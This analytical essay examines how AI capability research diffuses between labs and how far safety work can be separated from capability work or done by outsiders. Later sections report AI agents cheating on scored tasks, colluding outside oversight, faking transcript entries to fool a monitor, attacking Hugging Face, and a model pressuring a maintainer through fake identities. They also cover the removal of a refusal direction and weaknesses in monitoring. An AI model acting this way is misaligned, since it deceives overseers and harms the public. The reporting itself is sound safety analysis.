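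If Anthropic's count of exchanges is right, it is good evidence of large-scale copying, but it doesn't measure how much the copying improved anyone's model. The Chinese replies don't settle that either, since a company can both distil and do serious research of its own.

The agencies suggested that providers share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

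### What a product gives away

Rivals sometimes learn most from seeing that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon repeated after one showed it was possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little information. In Cottier's study, too, publicity about GPT-3's capabilities was the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models.

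A rival's researchers cannot see how the developer achieved a result, so they have to work it out by experiment and then train a new model, which might take another three months. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, still spent much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying had not saved them most of the compute that research takes.

This delay is a reason to be careful with stories about rivals catching up in days. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Z.AI released GLM-5, a model with similar abilities, within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody could have studied Opus 4.6, copied its methods and trained a large model from scratch in a week, so Z.AI must already have been working towards the same abilities. The article does not suggest that Z.AI borrowed anything.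 Rivals can copy an improvement faster when it comes after pre-training, for instance from further reinforcement learning or from letting a model reason for longer.

### Open-weight models and theft

A developer that releases a model's weights gives others all of the model's capabilities. Running a model is much cheaper than creating one. Cottier estimated that compute for the largest realistic deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about 20 percent as much as developing it, with an interval of 10 to 68 percent.

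Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release the full recipe for training it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable open-weight releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included a full account of the training data. A rival can therefore use or freely distil such a model without being able to make its successor. Open-weight models also help the richest labs, which can study a method from DeepSeek and apply it with ten times the compute.

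Theft would give the thief what an open release gives everyone, a finished model without the skill to build the next one. Cottier left theft and leaks out of his 2022 study because they did not seem to have played a part up to then, though a victim might never notice a successful theft. The motive for theft has grown since. A thief gains little from a model that open-weight developers will match in a few months, so the most tempting targets are unreleased models. A lab that withholds a model for safety reasons therefore has to protect it even more carefully.

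### How far behind the followers are

The lag of open-weight developers is easy to measure because anyone can test their models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

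There is no steady trend in these figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 was less than two months old when K3 came out, so K3 had matched an older model. If Moonshot did train on Fable 5's answers, as the agencies allege, this distillation did not give K3 all of Fable 5's ability.

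Epoch AI used a different index and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, measured daily from January to late May 2026. The lag was three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model's lead was within statistical error. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher raised the lag to six months.

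Trailing labs look further behind on tests they cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in an evaluation that included two benchmarks with questions developers had not seen. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

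The gap also depends on the skill. For hacking, where delay matters a great deal to defenders, Barry gives the October 2026 gap in the title of *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier reported narrower gaps than the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but it warned in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

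American models still have a short lead over Chinese ones. The true lead is probably longer than tests can show, because closed labs have stronger models that they have not released. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, led some people to think the lead was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the model had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one popular ranking, but later measurements still show an American lead.

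The nearest competitors of a lab such as Anthropic are other closed labs, whose models score close to its own. On Epoch AI's index in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The margins of error around all four scores overlap. Kimi K2.6, then among the best open-weight models, scored 152.

None of these figures directly measures diffusion. A follower three months behind may have copied the leader, or may have made the same discoveries independently. A developer that starts later can also reach a given level with fewer chips. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to do so falls about threefold each year.

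### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab discovers a training method that puts it six months ahead of its rivals, and 70 percent of the gain reaches them after three months. The lab keeps its six-month lead until then, when the rivals gain 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 months and the lead falls to 1.8 months. The remaining 30 percent depends on things that don't reach rivals, such as engineering skill and unpublished details.

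The rivals now stand 4.2 months further on than they would have without the lab's discovery. They stay ahead of schedule only until the date when they would have found the method themselves, because from then on they would have had the whole gain anyway. Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3 and the two ends of his interval give three possible dates:

| When rivals would have found it themselves | The lab's lead | How long rivals are 4.2 months ahead of schedule |
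|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 6 months, until month 1 | Never |
| After 6 months | 6 months, then 1.8 from month 3 to month 6 | 3 months |
| After 18 months | 6 months, then 1.8 from month 3 to month 18 | 15 months |

The method spreads equally fast in every row, but the harm from sharing it ranges from none to giving rivals the method more than a year sooner. If the lab could keep the method from spreading for another three months, the rivals' gain would shrink by three months in each of the last two rows. Rivals who would have found the method themselves after six months would then gain nothing from the lab's work, while those who would have needed 18 months would still get it a year early.

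The example understates how much the lab's research can help its rivals. Rivals who get a better method early can use it to make other discoveries sooner, and they keep those discoveries after the date when they would have found the method themselves. If AI systems do much of the research, a temporary gain could compound in this way.

A lab cannot reliably save its lead for later safety work, because the lead shrinks as its methods reach competitors. A lab that is six months ahead could stop for six months to study its model before anyone caught up, but once most of the method has spread, it could stop for less than two months.

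### Whether one lab's choices matter

Critics of combined labs conclude that because research spreads quickly, a careful lab's capability work mostly speeds up other companies. In the example, the lab gains six months and its five rivals gain a total of 21 months. Defenders conclude from the same evidence, the small gap between developers, that one lab's restraint would change little.

The two conclusions conflict, however. A lab's restraint slows its rivals if they depend on its discoveries, but its work hardly speeds them up if they would soon have made those discoveries themselves. The lab's effect depends on how much sooner rivals get a finding than they would have without it, and that could be a long or a short time even when the gap between developers is small.

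GPT-3 is the best evidence for the critics. DeepMind and Google already had the means to build such a model, but they weren't convinced it was worth doing until OpenAI did it. The rush to copy o1 looks similar, although nobody has made a comparable estimate of when others would have developed reasoning models on their own. Barnett's results favour the defenders for ordinary improvements, because a small group with a few chips could have made many of them. A lab that worries about speeding up the field should therefore worry most about being the first to demonstrate a new kind of ability, and less about making a known method 10 percent more efficient.

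Anthropic's policy of not publishing its capability research blocks only one of the routes by which that research reaches competitors. Its staff can still leave, its products still show what is possible, and some of its customers train their own models on its models' outputs. SSI blocked more of these routes by having no products, which is an advantage of building models without selling them. Having no products would not keep rivals from developing the same ideas if they are already working on them.

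The dispute over distillation complicates the argument that American labs can't slow down because China would overtake them. If distillation really is the core of how Chinese companies develop models, they would slow down too if American labs released fewer new models. American restraint would affect them much less if China's progress is home-grown, as its ministries say. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since Epoch AI thinks distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in compute but does not remove it. That suggests Chinese developers would still advance, but more slowly.

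The advisory names models from four American companies as targets. If only Anthropic withdrew its model, Claude, distillers could switch to GPT, Gemini or Grok and lose little. If all four companies held back their newest models, distillers would have nothing equally good to use. Fast diffusion therefore weakens the case for restraint by one lab but strengthens the case for restraint that the leading labs agree on.

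Research may also spread more slowly in the future. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap with China could be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own research. Epoch AI expects this effect to grow over the next few years, and says frontier labs could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers. In that case one lab's decisions would matter more, because its rivals would have fewer ways to learn what it had done.

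### Whether safety methods spread as quickly

If safety findings spread as fast as capabilities, it would matter less who made them. An outside institute could publish a method and every lab could use it. A lab that did capability, safety and deployment work itself could justify being at the frontier by what it shared, as Anthropic does when it speaks of a race to the top.

Labs are willing to publish safety methods, so competitors can get them without setting up thousands of fraudulent accounts. But competitors have less to prompt them to adopt these methods. When a new model solves harder problems, a rival can see at once that it is possible, and its customers will ask for the same. The rival cannot see an accident that a safety method prevented, so the method's success does not push it to catch up in the same way.

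Control, Redwood's approach to using a model that may be working against its developer, has reached more than one lab. Delaney and colleagues found nothing on it from Google DeepMind up to July 2024, but the company's 2025 safety plan included it, and OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents now does a similar job. Published plans are a rough guide to what a company does internally, but control seems to have taken a year or more to spread, while labs copied o1 within months. Labs also had a commercial reason to adopt control, which made it an easy case.

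Open-weight developers match a closed lab's hacking ability after a few months, but they have not matched its supervision of users and cannot easily do so. A closed lab runs its model on its own computers, where it can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek can do this for customers of their own services, but not for anyone who has downloaded the weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the safeguards of open-weight models are easy to bypass for this reason, and that AISI fears defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

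Distillation can also spread a lab's capability work without its safety work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, warned that distilled models can lack the safeguards of the originals (RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*). A developer that copies a model chooses which questions to ask it. If it asks about programming and mathematics, it will collect few examples of the model refusing to help with a crime, and its own model will have few refusals to learn from.

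Cost widens the gap between how quickly competitors adopt capability methods and how quickly they adopt safety methods. OpenAI can spare the extra compute for its monitoring more easily than a company with a tenth of its chips. That company is trying to catch up and has to take the compute from other work. Better capability methods usually save it money, so it has a strong reason to adopt them first.

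Outside researchers can still get a safety method to many developers if it takes little compute, works on any model and needs little inside knowledge. A method that needs extra compute, or only works when the developer controls access to the model, will be harder to spread, both for outside researchers and for a lab that does capability, safety and deployment work itself and hopes its rivals will copy the method. The safety methods that have spread most easily also improve the product, as training on human feedback did.

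## Whether safety research can be separated from capability research

Training on human feedback spread quickly because it made models better behaved and more useful. Methods like this are hard to assign to one organisation. An outside institute can't easily take over safety work that consists of training the lab's own model. A safety method that makes models easier to sell will speed up the race wherever its inventors work, because the labs will use it. In guidance quoted under *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours call the distinction between safety and capability research "extremely fuzzy". They admit to a poor record of predicting which research will help safety.

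### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works in four steps:

1. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can score answers nobody has read.
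4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model until its answers earn higher scores.

The method addresses a real safety problem. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what makes an answer helpful and harmless, but people can often recognise such an answer. The method also helps turn a program that continues text into an assistant that customers will pay for.

Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research, partly because Constitutional AI built on it. The company argues that its work on debate and automated red-teaming (using models to find inputs that make a model misbehave) also needed RLHF, and that more honest models can help with alignment research. It also sees RLHF's commercial value as an advantage, since developers may invest more in safety once they see that it makes models more valuable. Critics think RLHF did harm because of that commercial value.

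Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He never expected it to be enough, because people struggle to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the problems that would come afterwards. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on its deeper flaws. More ambitious plans, such as debate, also need a model that learns from human judgement.

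Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that imitation, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought that withholding it would have hidden what models could do, making later progress more abrupt. But he conceded that the follow-up methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so he could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

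A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter argued that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the convenient chat interface mattered more, and that people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on good conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

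The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards building it. Both estimates of the delay are guesses, and they cover ChatGPT as a whole, to which RLHF was only one contribution.

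A comparison of two OpenAI models gives some direct evidence. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Other participants pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. The critic later cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, as an example of how badly a product could behave without RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess.

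Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed the method anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but the earlier start gave companies more time to sell RLHF as well as giving safety researchers more time to build on it. Nobody has measured what each group did with that time, which determines whether the earlier start was worthwhile.

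RLHF was intended as safety research, but it also advanced capabilities. In *Safety isn’t safety without a social model*, Critch argues more generally that no technical field, including AI alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of who uses its ideas and how.

### Safety benchmarks that rise with ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They defined "safetywashing" as presenting an improvement in general ability as progress on safety, and checked how many popular safety benchmarks allowed this.

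Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the single scale on which the models differed most. This scale captured about 71 percent of the variation, and a model's position on it became its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the models came in the same order on both, and minus 100 percent that the order was reversed. They called anything below 40 percent low. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, is 81.5 percent.

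| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
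| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. The MT-Bench result is directly relevant to RLHF. People tend to prefer answers from more capable models, so a lab could raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model. This supports the critics' suspicion of the label, but it does not show that RLHF itself made models more capable.

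Sometimes a better measure can separate safety from capability. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days they give a 70 percent chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards being right more often, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent. Root-mean-square calibration error, which isolates calibration, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. A lab that reported the Brier score could present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one.

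A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability, but the correlation suggests that labs will improve the property anyway as their models grow. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse. Their study left out interpretability, among other fields, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Later studies tested models as agents. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

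Wang and colleagues also found that two measures from the same benchmark could differ widely in their correlation with a standard knowledge test. In R-Judge, a model has to identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with the knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. On the benchmark's headline measure, a program that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

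Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B got the safest score, but it was also one of the weakest models on science questions and may have been too incompetent to do much harm. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks after testing seven models, but it disappeared once they had tested eighteen.

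### How tightly safety work is tied to building models

Benchmarks can show that a safety property does not automatically improve as models become more capable, but they do not show who is in a position to improve it. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, for example, yet developers usually train that resistance into the model itself. When deciding how to divide the work between organisations, it is more useful to consider what researchers need for it.

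| Kind of safety work | What it requires | What could move outside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, such as RLHF | A place in the lab's own training run | Inventing methods and trying them on other models |
| Monitoring and control | The lab's internal tools and records of its agents' actions | Designing monitors and testing them on copies or simulations |
| Interpretability | The model's parameters | Most of the research, if outsiders can get the parameters |
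| Model organisms | A model that researchers can retrain, often a small one | Nearly all of it |
| Testing behaviour | The ability to question the model and give it tasks | Nearly all of it |

Training methods are the hardest part of safety research to hand over. In inoculation prompting, a recent example from Anthropic, researchers train a model on examples of cheating at programming tests but add prompts that ask it to cheat. The model then does not learn to cheat when nobody asks. A university could have discovered this method on an open-weight model, but only the lab can add it to the training of its next product, and the lab also has to check that it works with the rest of that training.

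Interpretability is easier to separate because researchers can study a finished model without helping to train it. Their findings may still help engineers improve products, as Ellen warns. Research on model organisms (models built with a deliberate flaw) has less commercial use, so it is easy to leave to others and unlikely to speed up the race.

Testing is the easiest kind of safety research to do outside the company that built the model. Wang and her four co-authors, all independent researchers, tested models from nine organisations through the same kind of connection that customers use. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models, and in 2025 it ran a pilot alignment evaluation with OpenAI. Some tests require more than questioning a model, but rival developers can evaluate each other's models without merging their research.

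A test built for safety research can end up advancing capabilities. GPQA was designed to be hard enough for experiments in which people try to get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Developers now routinely use it to measure scientific ability.

### Whether better safety methods can raise risk

Safety research could also speed up the race without making any model more capable. People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* uses RLHF as an example. If the method makes models more reliable, a lab may feel comfortable releasing a more powerful one than it otherwise would.

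The essay works this out for a single lab. Let S be the amount of safety work that others have done, and C the level of capability the lab chooses to deploy. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e<sup>−C/S</sup>, so it falls as capability rises and improves with safety work. If all goes well, the lab gets a benefit of C + k, where k is the value it places on life without AI. A catastrophe is worth zero. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise:

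(C + k) × e<sup>−C/S</sup>

A little more capability raises the benefit by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops when the two are equal, at C = S − k. With k set at 1 for illustration, the results are:

| Safety work, S | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
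| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Each doubling of safety work leads the lab to more than double its capability, so the world becomes more dangerous. If k were zero, the chance of survival would stay at 37 percent regardless of the amount of safety work. The last column shows that safety work raises the chance of survival when a law or the limits of the lab's technology prevent it from responding this way.

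The best reply to the argument came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that labs are holding back a lot because of safety worries. If labs are already going as fast as they can, better safety methods can't make them less cautious. The reader added that much technical safety work shows people how large the risks are, which should make them more careful. The essay's author agreed that labs were showing little restraint but thought there was a good chance this would change.

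OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model until it had better safeguards, then restored limited access. That was probably sensible, but it is also an example of risk compensation, because the new safeguards allowed the company to resume using the model. As labs become more cautious, a safety advance can speed them up more.

Competition gives companies another reason to trade safety gains for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a 2022 model in which companies trying to beat their rivals can trade away the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But in the model, safety improvements always reduce risk if companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough leaves the world worse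 off, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that safety research can either encourage or discourage a capability race. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and two firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. The firms race if that risk is low, so a method that makes it less dangerous to get ahead of safety knowledge can encourage racing. Faster progress in safety knowledge favours restraint, because firms that keep pace with it can still improve their products quickly, but it never rules out a race.

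How much safety research helps also depends on whether anything limits the labs' speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes three racing labs that each give safety 5 percent of their compute and together face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising every lab's safety share to 25 percent cuts that chance to 53.6 percent, while a common rule that slows the labs by limiting compute for capability research cuts it to 4.1 percent. The starting figures are illustrative, so the comparison is more informative than the exact percentages.

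### When AI agents do both kinds of research

OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than human researchers on an alignment task in an April 2026 experiment. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap the task measured. They also found ways to cheat to get high scores.

Anthropic has since used agents to correct specific failures in models. Anthropic says that an agent reads earlier research, picks a method to try, and retrains the model with it, which takes about half an hour on a single chip. The agent then tests the result on safety benchmarks and tries to improve the score over many rounds. An agent could do capability research in almost the same way, using a programming test instead of the safety benchmarks. The two kinds of work no longer require different skills, so a lab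 can switch an agent from one to the other by giving it a different goal.

This makes it harder to keep capability research out of a safety institute, but it also makes some training research easier to move there. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

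An outside group might therefore not need the strongest agent to improve a strong model, though it would still need permission to retrain that model. It can already retrain open-weight models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an open-source agent that uses further training to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias, with little human help.

Anthropic considers this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because fixes are measured with a benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person. But how safe it is depends on the benchmark. For example, an agent could raise a model's headline score on R-Judge by training it to call everything unsafe, a strategy that would outscore several real models. People still have to check that a fix works on new problems and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

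Some of the most important safety questions, such as whether a model is deceiving its testers, have no reliable benchmark. Anthropic cites a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people may not notice their mistakes. Much capability research is easier to score. For example, labs can measure whether a program runs faster. If labs give agents whatever work is easiest to check, capabilities and the simpler safety fixes will speed up together, while research on deception will still have to wait for human researchers.

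## Whether outsiders can get the access that safety research needs

Researchers outside the labs who study deception can study only what a lab lets them see. Anthropic argued in 2023 that a customer's access to another company's large model was not enough for much of the research it had in mind. Since then, labs have opened some of their models, records and offices to outsiders, which makes it clearer which research has to happen inside a lab.

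### Six levels of access

A customer can only ask a model questions, while an evaluator based at the lab can read internal documents and talk to staff. Several kinds of access fall between these two.

| Access | What outsiders can do | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Send requests to the released product | Does the product tell users what they want to hear? | What could the model do without its safeguards? |
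| Use with safeguards off | Send requests without the filters that block dangerous ones | How much could the model help a hacker? | How easily could someone train it to stop refusing? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples they choose | How easily could someone train it to stop refusing? | Which internal calculations make it refuse? |
| The parameters | Read and change the model's internal calculations | Which internal calculations make it refuse? | When in training did it learn to cheat? |
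| Training records | Follow how the model changed, and what it learned from | When in training did it learn to cheat? | Does the lab follow its own safety rules? |
| Employee-like access | Use internal tools, read documents and question staff | Does the lab follow its own safety rules? | Do rival labs have the same problems? |

Labs do not always grant access in this order. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its parameters, but usually not its training records. METR's investigators at OpenAI read the unedited reasoning of more than a thousand agents but could not ask the main model any questions.

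Even a developer's own employees cannot answer some safety questions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught their models to do well on those tests.

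### Testing and studying models from outside

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough harder tasks ready. It judged the model a roughly normal step forward, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. More access would have helped, but so would harder tests, which an outside group can write itself if it has the staff.

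METR relied much more on the company when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR 2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. In this kind of assessment, outsiders mostly judge whether the company's evidence makes sense.

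Government testers have found troubling behaviour too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and used them to press the maintainer of a real GitHub project to approve malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The test exposed a serious failure in a model AISI had not built, but it also let the model reach a member of the public. Anyone who tests such models therefore needs secure test environments as well as access, and labs have had trouble building secure environments themselves.

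Testers can learn how a model behaves from its answers, but researchers usually need its parameters, which open-weight models provide, to find out why. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. As a model processes a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests, and in each model they found a single pattern, or direction, that controlled refusal. The model stopped refusing harmful requests when they erased this direction, and refused harmless ones too when they added it.

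That experiment required more access than a customer gets, but not a job at the companies that built the models. The best open-weight models now trail the best public closed ones by months, so outsiders can look inside fairly advanced systems. They still cannot check whether the same mechanism works in Claude or GPT unless Anthropic or OpenAI lets them. They also miss any danger that first appears in a model the lab has not released, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

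### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR staff, including Cotra, and a Redwood researcher investigate that break-in on its premises for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and how their access changed during the investigation.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned how the company had assembled the data, it invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used a particular message board. The investigators checked a random sample of 100 messages against these transcripts and concluded that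 they had transcripts of the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

Early accounts of the break-in described one or two agents, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes, but METR found that about 700 had joined the attack. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents had discovered one another through a shared store of software packages, which they used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

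METR also came to a different view of the motive, concluding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They were taking a hacking test in which, by its designers' estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. Many agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had never switched on that check. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries faked to fool the check, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another.

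The investigation was safety research on how AI agents cooperate against their instructions, a subject that Delaney and colleagues expected labs to neglect. Outsiders did it within weeks, but they could not have done it without OpenAI's transcripts and the nine OpenAI researchers who answered their questions. Their work is good evidence that some safety research needs a lab's data but can be done by people who don't work for the lab.

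However, the investigation was limited to seven questions that OpenAI and METR had agreed on in advance. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. Anthropic's case for doing safety research in the lab rests partly on questions about how behaviour arises in training. METR did not try to answer that question here, so nobody knows how well outsiders would have done. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They could not run the model behind most of the attack, but OpenAI said that it had shut its own researchers out of that model too.

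Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an attacker's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have caught any. A lab's own staff would face the same problem with so much data, though they would have more time to check the results.

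METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses in the system as it existed up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He wanted them to stay at the company because an investigation after an accident comes too late to prevent it. They would check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees.

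Anthropic announced the first results on October 15. It had started giving a METR team employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

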